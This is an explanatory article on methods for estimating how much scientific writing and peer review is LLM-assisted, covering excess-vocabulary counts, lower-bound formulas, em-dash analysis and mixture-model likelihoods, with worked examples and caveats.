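# Measuring how much generative AI is used in research papers and peer reviews

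## What counts as AI use, and which records can show it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce and rewrite text. They came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers soon began using them to write papers and peer reviews, in which other researchers assess a manuscript for a journal or conference. Few authors disclose this, so since early 2024 several groups have tried to estimate how much scientific writing contains text that an LLM wrote or altered.

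Estimates of AI use in research papers differ widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) puts the share of 2024 articles with signs of LLM involvement at about 12% across all fields. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) puts it at 52% for biomedical papers from the same year. Statistical methods explain part of such a gap. A more basic reason is that "AI use" covers several activities, and the published percentages do not all measure the same thing.

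### From polishing to agents

The lightest common use is polishing, in which an author writes a paragraph and asks an LLM to improve its grammar or flow. In translation, the author drafts in another language, such as Korean, and the LLM supplies all of the English wording but none of the argument. In drafting, the author gives the LLM an outline or notes, and it writes the paragraphs. In the heaviest use, the LLM generates a whole manuscript from a short instruction. Agents, which are programs that let an LLM run code and handle files, can also carry out the analysis that the manuscript reports.

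The STM Association, the publishers' trade body, lists nine activities in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). It separates language refinement from drafting, and counts using a tool to significantly expand or rewrite a text as drafting. Other categories cover translation, figures, the presentation of data and code, and the search for references. The classification excludes the use of AI in the research itself, such as the analysis of raw data.

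It is hard to determine from the finished text alone how AI was used. If an agent ran the analysis and the author wrote it up by hand, the prose holds no trace of the agent. Translation and generation are hard to tell apart because the LLM chose the words in both cases. Gray concedes that word counts cannot distinguish a paper that an LLM generated entirely from one that it only edited.

How much of a trace an LLM leaves in a text depends on what the author asked it to do. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, a 2025 study of preprints and journal articles, Liang, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of several fields, and their estimate of LLM-modified text rose by only about 1%. A slightly broader request leaves a much stronger trace. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) gave ChatGPT real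 abstracts with the instruction "Revise the following sentences", and the word "significant" became twice as common in the computer science abstracts. Because different requests shift word frequencies by different amounts, they preferred to speak of "LLM impact" rather than a proportion of users.

Traces can also mislead. Many studies rely on marker words, such as "delves", which LLMs use more often than human authors did before 2023. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting these words, which would hide their use of LLMs. Geng and Trotta raise the possibility that authors who read a lot of LLM text start to write like an LLM even without using one.

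### Four percentages from one set of papers

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers with 200 sentences each, 40 papers contain no LLM text. In another 40, an LLM polished a few paragraphs, changing 20 sentences per paper. In 15 papers, it drafted the introduction and the discussion, which total 80 sentences per paper. In the last five, it wrote 180 of each paper's 200 sentences. The LLM therefore altered or generated 40 × 20 + 15 × 80 + 5 × 180 = 2,900 of the 20,000 sentences.

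Each paper has three authors and nobody appears twice, so there are 300 people. One author per assisted paper used the LLM, for a total of 60 people. Another 45 of the 300 use LLMs for other manuscripts but did not use one for these papers.

| What a study might report | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with any AI-assisted text | 60 of 100 papers | 60% |
| Sentences that an LLM altered or wrote | 2,900 of 20,000 sentences | 14.5% |
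| Papers that are mostly AI-generated | 5 of 100 papers | 5% |
| Authors who use LLMs for writing | 105 of 300 authors | 35% |

All four results are correct, and a headline writer could describe any of them as the share of research written with AI. Smaller choices also change the results. A researcher who sets the threshold for "AI-generated" at 30% of a paper's sentences finds 20 such papers instead of five. A method that overlooks light polishing misses 800 of the altered sentences, which lowers the 14.5% result to 10.5%.

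Published studies fall into all four rows. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of papers with LLM text anywhere in them. So do Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. Their estimate of 54% for 2025 covers every paper in which an LLM had some part, which is a weaker claim than the title could suggest. Liang and colleagues instead estimate the share of sentences, and put it at 22.5% in the abstracts of computer science preprints by September 2024. They count a sentence only if an LLM changed it substantially, beyond basic corrections of spelling and grammar.

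The source for the third row is *More Versus Better*, an editorial by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) about the journal *Organization Science*. According to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026), they found that most submissions by February 2026 used AI to some degree, and they separately counted texts that were at least 70% AI-generated. The fourth row comes from surveys. An author who reports using an LLM may have used it on one manuscript out of ten, so the share of users can't be converted into a share of papers.

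People, including some at the researchers' own university, have confused these quantities. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the sentence-level study, put the share of modified sentences in computer science abstracts at 17.5% for February 2024. Stanford HAI's article *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024) reported this as 17.5% of computer science *papers* having at least some content drafted by AI. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* made the same mistake. In the invented corpus, it would mean reporting 14.5% when the answer is 60%. The mistake is understandable, since the study's own summary gives the figure for "Computer Science papers" without mentioning sentences.

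### Abstracts and full texts

An abstract is the summary at the start of a paper, usually less than a tenth of its length. Databases provide abstracts for free, so much of the early work used only abstracts. If an LLM had written or edited the abstract in only 25 of the 60 assisted papers above, a perfectly accurate study of abstracts would report 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 53% of abstracts and 77% of full papers from 2025. By December the figures were 68% and 89%. In a longer text, authors have more chances to use an LLM, and words typical of LLMs have more chances to appear. To remove the effect of length, the researchers also tested a random 255-word passage from each paper, which is about the length of an abstract. Only 36% of those passages showed signs of LLM use in 2025.

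Abstracts therefore understate how many papers contain LLM text somewhere and overstate how much of a typical page an LLM has written or edited. Authors seem to use LLMs more for summary and argument than for technical description: the figure was 57% for passages from discussion sections and 28% for passages of equal length from methods sections. The vocabulary also differs. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, report that "enhanced" is more strongly associated with abstracts and "leveraged" with full texts, so a word list that works well on one may work poorly on the other.

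### The records and their gaps

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. arXiv is the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv and medRxiv serve biology and medicine. Preprints are free to read and have exact dates, so they are convenient for tracking monthly changes. But they include few papers from fields where researchers rarely post preprints, and some are never published in a journal.

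Authors can also replace a preprint after posting it. Saad and Ting used the latest version of each astronomy paper on arXiv, so a 2019 paper revised in 2024 may contain LLM text even though it is counted in a year that should have none. Geng and Trotta had the same problem with abstracts, so they used a copy of the arXiv records from before ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues left out the introductions of bioRxiv papers simply because they could not download the files in bulk.

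The usual sources for published biomedical work are PubMed, which indexes about 1.5 million papers a year, and PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's full-text archive. Holzwarth and colleagues began with 7.1 million papers from the archive's open-access portion. They kept those in English that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion, and ended with 1.2 million from 2017 onward. This sample excludes papers behind a subscription, as well as essays and most review articles, which lack the required sections. Three large journals, *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*, published about a sixth of the remaining papers.

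Dimensions is a database of research publications in all fields, with more than 140 million papers by its developers' count. Gray (2024) used it in *ChatGPT "contamination"* for an early estimate of AI use, when it had searchable full text for about 75% of articles. A search can count how many articles from 2023 contain "intricate", but not how often each article uses the word. Dimensions also dates papers only by year, so it can't show monthly trends. Gray counted only journal articles, so the estimate leaves out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

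None of these sources includes the manuscripts that journals rejected. Most journals keep submissions (manuscripts as first sent in, before any decision) and reviews confidential. The main public exception is OpenReview, a website where many AI conferences run their peer review and publish submissions along with the reviews. Research on AI-written reviews has therefore mostly studied reviewers in machine learning, who are unusually familiar with LLMs. Studies by people with access to a journal's own files, such as the *Organization Science* editorial, are rare.

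Publication delay also distorts comparisons. Gray estimates that authors finish a preprint perhaps a few weeks before it appears, but may have written a journal article six to twelve months before publication. An article dated January 2024 would then have been written between January and July 2023. While LLM use is rising, preprints will show more of it than journal articles of the same date, even if their authors behave identically. A low figure for articles published in 2023 is also weak evidence of how people were writing that year, because many of those articles were finished before ChatGPT existed.

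### Text from before ChatGPT as a control

Some researchers count the documents that contain marker words and compare the result with the number expected from earlier years. Others fit a mixture model, which treats the corpus as a blend of human and LLM text and finds the proportions that reproduce it best. Researchers can also run a detector, a program that classifies one text at a time, and count the texts it flags. Surveys, disclosure statements and hidden markers provide evidence that does not depend on style. Some researchers ignore wording and look for changes in how many papers authors submit.

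Nearly all of these methods rely on texts from before 30 November 2022. LLMs existed earlier, and authors already used tools such as Grammarly and Google Translate, but few researchers had access to an LLM that could rewrite a paragraph on request. Older papers can therefore serve as samples of human writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 2.1 million preprints, used abstracts from before 2023 as its human sample and had one of OpenAI's models rewrite them to create the LLM sample.

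Researchers can also measure a method's errors by running it on papers that predate ChatGPT, where any LLM writing it finds is almost certainly a false positive. Liang and colleagues ran their model on computer science abstracts from November 2022 and got 2.4%, which they attributed to false positives. An estimate of 3% from that model would therefore mean very little, but an estimate of 22.5% is far above the error.

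This control weakens with time because papers from 2021 only show how people wrote in 2021. An estimate for 2025 requires knowing how they would have written that year if nobody had used an LLM, and that counterfactual can no longer be observed. Saad and Ting extended the earlier word frequencies past 2020 under three assumptions, and the choice among them could raise their 54% estimate for 2025 by as much as 26 percentage points.

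### The first large studies, March and April 2024

During 2023 the evidence was mostly chatbot phrases left in papers by mistake, such as "As an AI language model". A few dozen papers, among several million, had appeared with such phrases. In March 2024 a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* became notorious online because its introduction began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

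That same month, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) published the first large estimate, which concerned peer reviews, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences, depending on the conference. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the Nature group of journals. Their paper included tables of adjectives and adverbs that LLMs overuse. Gray searched for twelve of each in Dimensions between 18 and 22 March and estimated that at least 60,000 articles published in 2023, slightly over 1% of the total, were LLM-assisted.

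On 1 April the Stanford-led group behind the review study released *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, which extended its method to 950,965 preprints and journal articles and produced the 17.5% figure for computer science. Geng and Trotta released their analysis of one million arXiv abstracts later that month, having completed a first version before they saw the group's two papers. They estimated an LLM share of about 35% in computer science, twice the Stanford-led group's figure for nearly the same texts. Holzwarth and colleagues later traced the difference to the prompts and models the two teams had used to generate their samples of LLM writing. In June Kobak and colleagues estimated that LLMs were used in at least 10% of PubMed abstracts from 2024, or at least 150,000 papers a year.

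## Counting words that became suddenly common

Gray and Kobak's team both based their estimates on counts of marker words. Their reasoning resembles how epidemiologists estimate excess deaths. Epidemiologists can't always tell which deaths a virus caused, so they compare the number of deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues modeled *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (journal version, 2025) on this method.

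To calculate the frequency gap, a researcher chooses the marker words and measures the share of documents that contain at least one of them. The researcher then estimates what that share would have been without LLMs and subtracts that estimate from the measured share.

### Choosing the words

One way to find marker words is to have an LLM write text and compare it with human writing, as Liang and colleagues did for their tables of overused adjectives. The resulting list depends on which LLM they used and what they asked it to do. Kobak and colleagues avoided this by looking only at published abstracts. They took the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 PubMed abstracts in both 2023 and 2024, and calculated how far each word's 2024 frequency exceeded its expected frequency.

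The study measured the excess both as a ratio and as a difference, because each picks out different words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many, but both words are rare. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was unremarkable, even though the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. For "crucial", the difference was 3.7 points.

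Words can become common suddenly for reasons other than LLMs, as "pandemic" and "lockdown" did. The researchers therefore ran the same search for every year from 2013 and sorted the resulting 900 words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably". They sorted the words without seeing which year each came from. In 2021, when COVID papers were at their peak, there were 190 excess words, nearly all of them content words. In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease or laboratory technique can explain a surge in nouns, but is unlikely to explain why authors across medicine started writing "showcasing".

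Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* uses a formal procedure to select a shorter list of 21 words. A short list of distinctive words produces few false alarms, but it misses the many LLM-edited papers that contain none of them.

### Estimating the share without LLMs

Researchers must estimate the expected share from the years before ChatGPT, and they extrapolate in different ways. Kobak and colleagues used only 2021 and 2022. If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.3% in 2022, they would add the same increase for each of the next two years and expect 4.9% in 2024. If its frequency had fallen between 2021 and 2022, they would keep the 2022 value, which gives a higher expected share and a smaller gap than extending the decline would.

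Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. To be cautious, Gray assumed that each word would have kept growing at its fastest single-year rate from before 2023. "Additionally", for example, never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and 2022, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

### From a gap to a lower bound

In December 2025, 50% of the biomedical abstracts that Holzwarth and colleagues studied contained the word "these", while their straight-line trend predicted 33%. The difference implies that an LLM had a part in at least 17% of the abstracts.

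This is a minimum, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "these", and because many of the abstracts it edited would have contained the word anyway. Looking only at the 670 of the 1,000 abstracts that would not have contained "these" without an LLM partly corrects for the second problem. At least 170 of those 670, or 25%, gained the word. If LLM use was equally common among the other 330, at least 25% of all the abstracts were AI-assisted.

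The same argument in symbols uses four quantities. Let q be the observed share of documents with the marker word, p the share expected from human writing, b the share of documents that are AI-assisted, and r the word's frequency in those assisted documents. The observed share is a blend of the two kinds of document:

q = (1 − b)p + b·r

Subtracting p from both sides gives q − p = b(r − p), and therefore:

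b = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody can observe r directly, since that would require knowing which documents are AI-assisted. But r is a share, so it can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be and the result as small as it can be:

b ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) ≥ q − p

For "these", the simple gap is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17 and the stronger bound is 0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25. The true figure could be much higher. If 75% of assisted abstracts contained "these", the formula would give 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.40.

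### Estimates from simple gaps

Gray estimated AI use across all fields from the gap between the expected and actual number of articles containing certain words. The final test counted journal articles in the Dimensions database whose full text contained at least two of eight words: "additionally", "crucial", "valuable", "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" and "strategically". Before 2023, the share of such articles had never grown by more than 11.5% in a year. At that rate, there would have been about 849,000 in 2024, but Gray found 1,580,000. The surplus of roughly 731,000 was 12.2% of the year's articles. An earlier version of the test put the 2023 figure between 1.2% and 1.6%.

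A surplus could also arise if Dimensions had made more full texts searchable, because a full text contains more words than an abstract. Gray checked this with "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs have no obvious reason to favour. The surplus of papers with at least one of these words was 0.6%, and for two or more it was slightly below zero, so changes in the database can explain very little of the 12%.

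The choice of words matters more. With three very common words, "potential", "significant" and "these", the surplus was only 5.9%, mostly because the words are so common, not because LLM use was lower. Gray's counts imply about six million articles in 2024, of which some 62% would have contained at least one of the three words anyway. Only the remaining 38% could show any change. Dividing 5.9 by 38 gives a stronger bound of about 16%. The same correction raises the 12.2% from the eight-word test to about 14%, so the two results are fairly close.

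In abstracts alone, the eight-word test found a surplus of just 1.4%. A short text seldom contains two fairly uncommon words, whoever wrote it.

Kobak and colleagues took more care to find words suited to abstracts. They used 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, combined words into two sets, and counted an abstract if it contained any word from a set. One set held 291 style words that each appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and it gave a gap of 13.6%. The other held ten more common words, including "comprehensive", "insights" and "within", and gave 13.4%. The sets shared no words, so their agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on a few lucky word choices. The average, 13.5%, would mean at least 200,000 AI-assisted papers a year, and in some groups of papers the gap exceeded 40%.

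For comparison, the researchers measured the gap for "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" in 2021. It was 6.9%, about half as large.

### Using hundreds of words at once

A larger set of words catches more of the assisted papers but also more of the human ones. The table below shows the effect in an invented corpus where half of the papers are AI-assisted. Each marker word appears in 10% of human papers and 30% of assisted papers, independently of the others. The last column shows what a researcher would report after underestimating the human share p by one percentage point.

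| Words in the set | Expected share p | Observed share q | Gap q − p | Bound (q − p)/(1 − p) | Bound if p is set one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 62% | 21% | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 81% | 16% | 46% | 47% |
| 20 | 88% | 94% | 6% | 50% | 53% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% | 70% |

The simple gap never exceeds about a fifth, although the right answer is a half. It rises at first as words are added, then shrinks because most human papers soon contain at least one of the words too. The stronger bound keeps rising towards the right answer. With 20 words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one, so r is close to 1 and replacing it with 1 barely changes the result. However, the last column shows that with 40 words, a tiny error in p changes the result from 50% to 70%.

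Holzwarth and colleagues based their 2026 method on this trade-off. They ordered the 379 style words that Kobak's team had found by frequency, formed 19 sets that each contained all the words below some frequency limit, and calculated the stronger bound for each set. They discarded any set whose result had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, which removes the sets where p is too close to 1, and kept the highest remaining bound. Since words from the chosen set usually appeared in nearly all papers, they treated its bound as an estimate of the true share rather than a minimum.

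A poorly chosen set of words gives a much lower bound. For abstracts in December 2025, the best set gave a bound of 68%, while the 200 rarest words gave only 11%, less than the word "these" gave on its own.

The researchers applied the method to their 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central and to 255-word passages from them.

| Share with signs of LLM use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
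| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| 255-word passages from Discussion sections | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 255-word passages from Methods sections | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |

The 31% for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice the 13.5% that Kobak's team reported for the same year. The two samples differ somewhat, since PubMed Central holds only part of what PubMed indexes, but most of the increase comes from replacing the simple gap with the stronger bound and choosing words to maximise that bound. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that LLM use doubled between the studies.

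The figure for whole Methods sections reached 54% in December 2025, compared with 32% for passages, so in many papers an LLM seems to have edited only some paragraphs of the Methods.

Kobak at first suspected that the totals were a miscalculation, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report on the study. The team checked the work repeatedly before accepting it. Other scientists quoted in the report found the high figures plausible but warned that this sample may not represent the scientific literature as a whole.

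### How often the words appear

The studies so far record only whether a document contains a marker word, so a paper that uses "crucial" once counts the same as one that uses it fifteen times. In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler instead scored each paper by the rate at which it used 228 marker words. The study covered 7.3 million full texts published between 2020 and 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. It found evidence of LLM influence in 12% of articles from 2023, 36% from 2024 and 57% from 2025.

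As Holzwarth and colleagues describe the calculation, Siler compared the distribution of these rates before and after 2022. If the two distributions matched, there would be no sign of LLMs. The estimate is the part of the newer distribution that lies outside the older one.

One criticism of this method is that it undercounts, because some people use many marker words and some AI-assisted papers contain few. Suppose that 60% of human papers have a low rate of marker words, 30% a medium rate and 10% a high rate, while for AI-assisted papers the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. If half of all papers are assisted, the combined shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. Only the high group is larger than it would be if all papers were human, at 35% instead of 10%, so the method would report that 25% of papers are assisted, half the true figure. The estimate would be exact only if no assisted paper had a rate that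 also occurs in human papers.

The criticism is sound, so 57% is better read as a minimum, provided that human writing has not changed. The 77% figure may not apply to Siler's articles, which cover many fields besides biomedicine and come from four publishers. Siler's approach also has an advantage for long texts, because the rate of marker words per thousand words need not rise with length.

### A marker that is not a word

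Many readers associate the em-dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, with ChatGPT. LLMs use it often, while most keyboards have no key for it. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) tested whether it had become more common in medRxiv preprints. PubMed was unsuitable for this test because it replaces most typographic punctuation with plainer characters.

Czuma fixed the analysis plan in advance and examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints. The share containing at least one em-dash was 4.2% before ChatGPT's release and 11.6% afterwards. By year, it rose from 4.0% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

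Czuma tested the result in two ways. The first was to split the years before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date, 30 June 2021, to see whether em-dashes were already spreading. The two periods differed by 0.13 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The second was to look at parts of a paper that few authors would ask an LLM to improve. The share rose only from 0.2% to 0.5% in acknowledgments and barely moved from zero in data availability statements. If medRxiv's conversion software had begun inserting em-dashes, they should have appeared in those sections too.

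As Czuma warns, the 20.3% is not an estimate of how many preprints are AI-assisted, since some people like em-dashes and some LLM users delete them. Putting the 2025 figure into the bound, with 4.2% as the human share, gives (0.203 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042), or at least 17% AI-assisted. The bound is weak because most assisted papers contain no em-dash. Even among the 2025 preprints that declared AI use, only 32% had one in the Discussion.

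That last figure offers a rough value for r, which normally can't be observed. With r = 0.32 instead of 1, the formula gives about 58% instead of 17% from the same data, which shows how much the estimate depends on r when a marker is rare. The 58% figure should be treated with caution, because authors who declare AI use may differ from those who use it without declaring it, and about a fifth of the declarations that Czuma's automatic search found were mistaken.

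It is unclear why em-dashes had hardly increased in 2023, when the marker words were already rising. Czuma suggests that medical researchers adopted LLMs slowly and that the tools became more useful, but adds that the data can't separate these causes. Newer LLMs may also use more em-dashes than older ones, in which case part of the growth in em-dashes reflects a change in the tools rather than in the number of people using them. The same could be true of marker words.

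### How reliable is the 2026 estimate?

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 simulated documents with 500 marker words, each between 1.5 and six times as common in the LLM documents as in the human ones. They varied the share of LLM documents from none to all, and the method estimated the share to within two percentage points every time.

This confirms that the algebra works and that picking the highest bound does not inflate the estimate under these conditions. But the simulation took its human word frequencies from a batch of documents written entirely by humans whose writing habits had not changed. In real papers from 2025 those frequencies are unknown, and the researchers had to estimate them by extending a line from 2018–2022. The simulation does not test whether that line is right.

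It also drew every word independently, whereas real marker words now tend to appear together. A study by Kousha and Thelwall, summarised in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025), found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Some correlation is inevitable when a corpus mixes assisted and unassisted papers. But if the words also cluster in heavily edited papers, lightly edited ones may contain none of them. In that case, r stays below 1 even for a large set of words, and the method undercounts.

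#### When the human share is already high

The larger concern, shown in the last column of the invented example, is that human authors' word habits may change. In an analysis of full papers with a fixed list of 251 words, Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of the words in 83% of papers from 2022 and 95% of papers from 2025. If human authors' habits had not changed since 2022, the estimate would be (0.95 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.71. If p, the share of human-written papers containing at least one of the words, had instead risen three points to 86%, the estimate would be (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.64.

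The published estimate for this list is 68%, which implies that the researchers' trend line put p at about 84%. The 77% in their main results comes from a larger set of words, for which p is even closer to 100%. Their standard errors, about two percentage points in both cases, account for the scatter of past years around a straight line but not for the possibility that the trend curves.

Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 terms suspected of marking AI-written text and 84 ordinary medical phrases, such as "control group", from 2000 to 2024. The ordinary phrases stayed fairly stable, but the suspected marker terms began to rise in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, perhaps because authors were adopting translation and grammar tools such as DeepL and Grammarly.

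Suppose a word appeared in 10% of papers in 2018, 2019 and 2020, in 11% in 2021 and in 12% in 2022. A straight line fitted to all five years predicts 13.1% for 2025. If the recent growth of one point a year had continued, the figure would have been 15%. The line would then set p too low, and the method would attribute the difference to LLMs. If the growth after 2020 was temporary, the line could instead set p too high.

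telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a blog post by an astronomy journal editor, proposes a control for this: compare two periods that both predate LLMs, such as 2006–2010 and 2011–2015, and see whether similar changes appear. The editor had Saad and Ting's astronomy study in mind, but the test would suit the biomedical estimate just as well. Kobak and colleagues did something close to it. In no year from 2013 to 2019 did they find a single word whose frequency exceeded the expected value by more than one percentage point. That is reassuring about individual words. It is less so about a set of several hundred, where many small drifts could add up, and where the formula then magnifies the total.

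Some evidence also supports Geng and Trotta's concern that people pick up vocabulary from LLMs. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words such as "delve" became more common in unscripted podcast conversation after ChatGPT's release. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this, but also note that some authors now avoid the best-known marker words. They expect both effects to be smaller and slower than those of direct editing by LLMs.

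With q at 95%, the estimate falls to one half only if p is 90%. For p to be that high, the share of human papers containing a marker word would have had to rise by seven points in three years, when the extended trend implies a rise of only about one. A moderate error in the extrapolation would therefore change the exact figure of 77% but not the claim that most biomedical papers from 2025 are AI-assisted.

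#### Longer papers

Saad and Ting ran a more damaging test, applying the 2026 method to the full texts of astronomy papers. It gave 47% for 2025 with 38 marker words. It gave 51% with ten neutral words, including "galaxy", "redshift" and "observed", when the result should have been zero.

Saad and Ting traced the false result to paper length. The main text of a typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, so each word had more chances to appear at least once. The formula magnifies this effect when the words are very common. If 98% of papers are expected to contain at least one of the words and 99% do, the extra 1% is half of the remaining 2%, so the method gives an estimate of 50%. When they counted how often the neutral words appeared relative to length, most of the excess disappeared.

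The biomedical figures aren't necessarily wrong by a similar amount. The straight line accounts for any steady growth in length that began before 2023, and biomedical papers may not have grown as astronomy papers did. But Holzwarth and colleagues didn't test their estimator on neutral words, so there is no direct evidence that full biomedical papers are free of the problem. It is much less likely to affect their 255-word passages, which are about the same length every year. The 57% for Discussion passages in 2025 is therefore stronger evidence of widespread use than the 77% for full papers.

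#### Who adopts LLMs

The stronger bound also assumes that LLM use is equally common among papers that would have contained a marker word anyway and papers that would not. That assumption can fail. Suppose 100 authors write in their first language and 100 do not, and each has one paper. Nobody in the first group uses an LLM, and 80 of their papers contain a marker word. Everyone in the second group uses one, which raises the number of their papers containing a marker word from 40 to 100.

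The expected share is 120 out of 200, or 60%, and the observed share is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The simple gap gives a valid minimum of 30%. The stronger bound gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, which is not a valid minimum because the true figure is 50%.

Real authors differ in the same direction, but less sharply. Before ChatGPT, papers from countries where English is not the majority language contained fewer marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLM use in 2025 was higher in these countries, at 72%, than in mainly English-speaking countries, at 37%. Weighted by each group's number of papers, these figures average about 61%, while applying the same word list to the whole corpus at once gives 68%. The comparison is rough because the paper counts cover all years since 2017 and some papers list no country, but it suggests that pooling all authors may add several points to the overall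 estimate.

#### The comparison with surveys

Holzwarth and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that surveys are consistent with them. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, and the true share may be higher because some people don't like to admit it. This support is useful because a survey doesn't depend on word frequencies or on any assumption about how language would have changed without LLMs.

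The survey result supports only the general level of the estimate, because a survey counts people, not papers. The share of papers is lower than the share of users when authors use an LLM for only some manuscripts, and higher when papers have several authors. A survey result of 70% is as compatible with 60% of papers being AI-assisted as it is with 77%.

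## Estimating the blend of human and machine text

The lower bounds from word counts are loose because nobody can observe r, the frequency of a marker word in AI-assisted documents. In their 2024 study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues estimated r by having an LLM write reviews and measuring how often each word appeared. They could then calculate which proportions of human and LLM text best fitted new reviews. Their group later applied this mixture model to research papers, and other researchers have used it to judge when individual authors began using LLMs.

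### Two samples of known origin

The method needs a sample of human text and a sample of LLM text. In their 2025 study of papers, Liang and colleagues used papers from 2020 as the human sample.

The LLM sample requires more care. An LLM given only a title invents results and makes unfounded claims, so its vocabulary would differ from a real paper's for reasons unrelated to style. The researchers instead had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines, then expand each outline into a full paragraph. The new paragraph has nearly the same content as the original, so the differences in wording mostly reflect the LLM's style. The procedure also imitates scientists who write down their main points and let an LLM turn them into prose.

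The researchers then split both samples into sentences and calculated the share of sentences in each sample that contained each word. In the study of reviews, they used only adjectives, which gave the most stable results. For papers, they used the full vocabulary so that their choice of which words to count could not influence the estimate.

### Finding the most likely proportions

For each word, let p be the share of human sentences that contain it and r the share of LLM sentences that do. The word-count formula defines p and r the same way, but for documents instead of sentences. Let a be the unknown share of sentences in the new corpus that come from an LLM.

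The probability of a given sentence s in human text, P(s), is a product with one factor for every word in the vocabulary. The factor is p if the sentence contains the word and 1 − p if it doesn't. The probability in LLM text, Q(s), is the same product with r in place of p. If a share a of the corpus comes from an LLM, the probability of the sentence is (1 − a)P(s) + aQ(s). Multiplying these probabilities over all sentences gives the likelihood of the whole corpus, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

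L(a) = Σ log[(1 − a)P(s) + aQ(s)]

The estimate is the value of a between 0 and 1 that makes L(a) as large as possible.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of the single word "crucial", which appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences. A new corpus has 100,000 sentences, and 1,800 of them contain the word. The log-likelihood is then:

L(a) = 1,800 × log(0.01 + 0.04a) + 98,200 × log(0.99 − 0.04a)

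The log-likelihood is −9,068 when a is 10%, −9,015 when a is 20% and −9,055 when a is 30%. Its maximum is at exactly 20%, where the 80,000 human sentences would contribute 800 occurrences and the 20,000 LLM sentences 1,000, matching the observed total. With only one word, the calculation reduces to the earlier formula, (q − p) / (r − p), which gives 0.008 / 0.04, or 20%.

The likelihood is more useful with several words because it combines the evidence from all of them. Suppose the vocabulary also includes "intricate", which appears in 0.2% of human sentences and 2% of LLM sentences. Sentences now fall into four kinds, and the table shows how many of each to expect if a is 20%.

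| Sentence contains | P(s) | Q(s) | Expected number in 100,000 | Share of these from an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.00002 | 0.00100 | 22 | 93% |
| Only "intricate" | 0.00198 | 0.01900 | 538 | 71% |
| Only "crucial" | 0.00998 | 0.04900 | 1,778 | 55% |
| Neither word | 0.98802 | 0.93100 | 97,662 | 19% |

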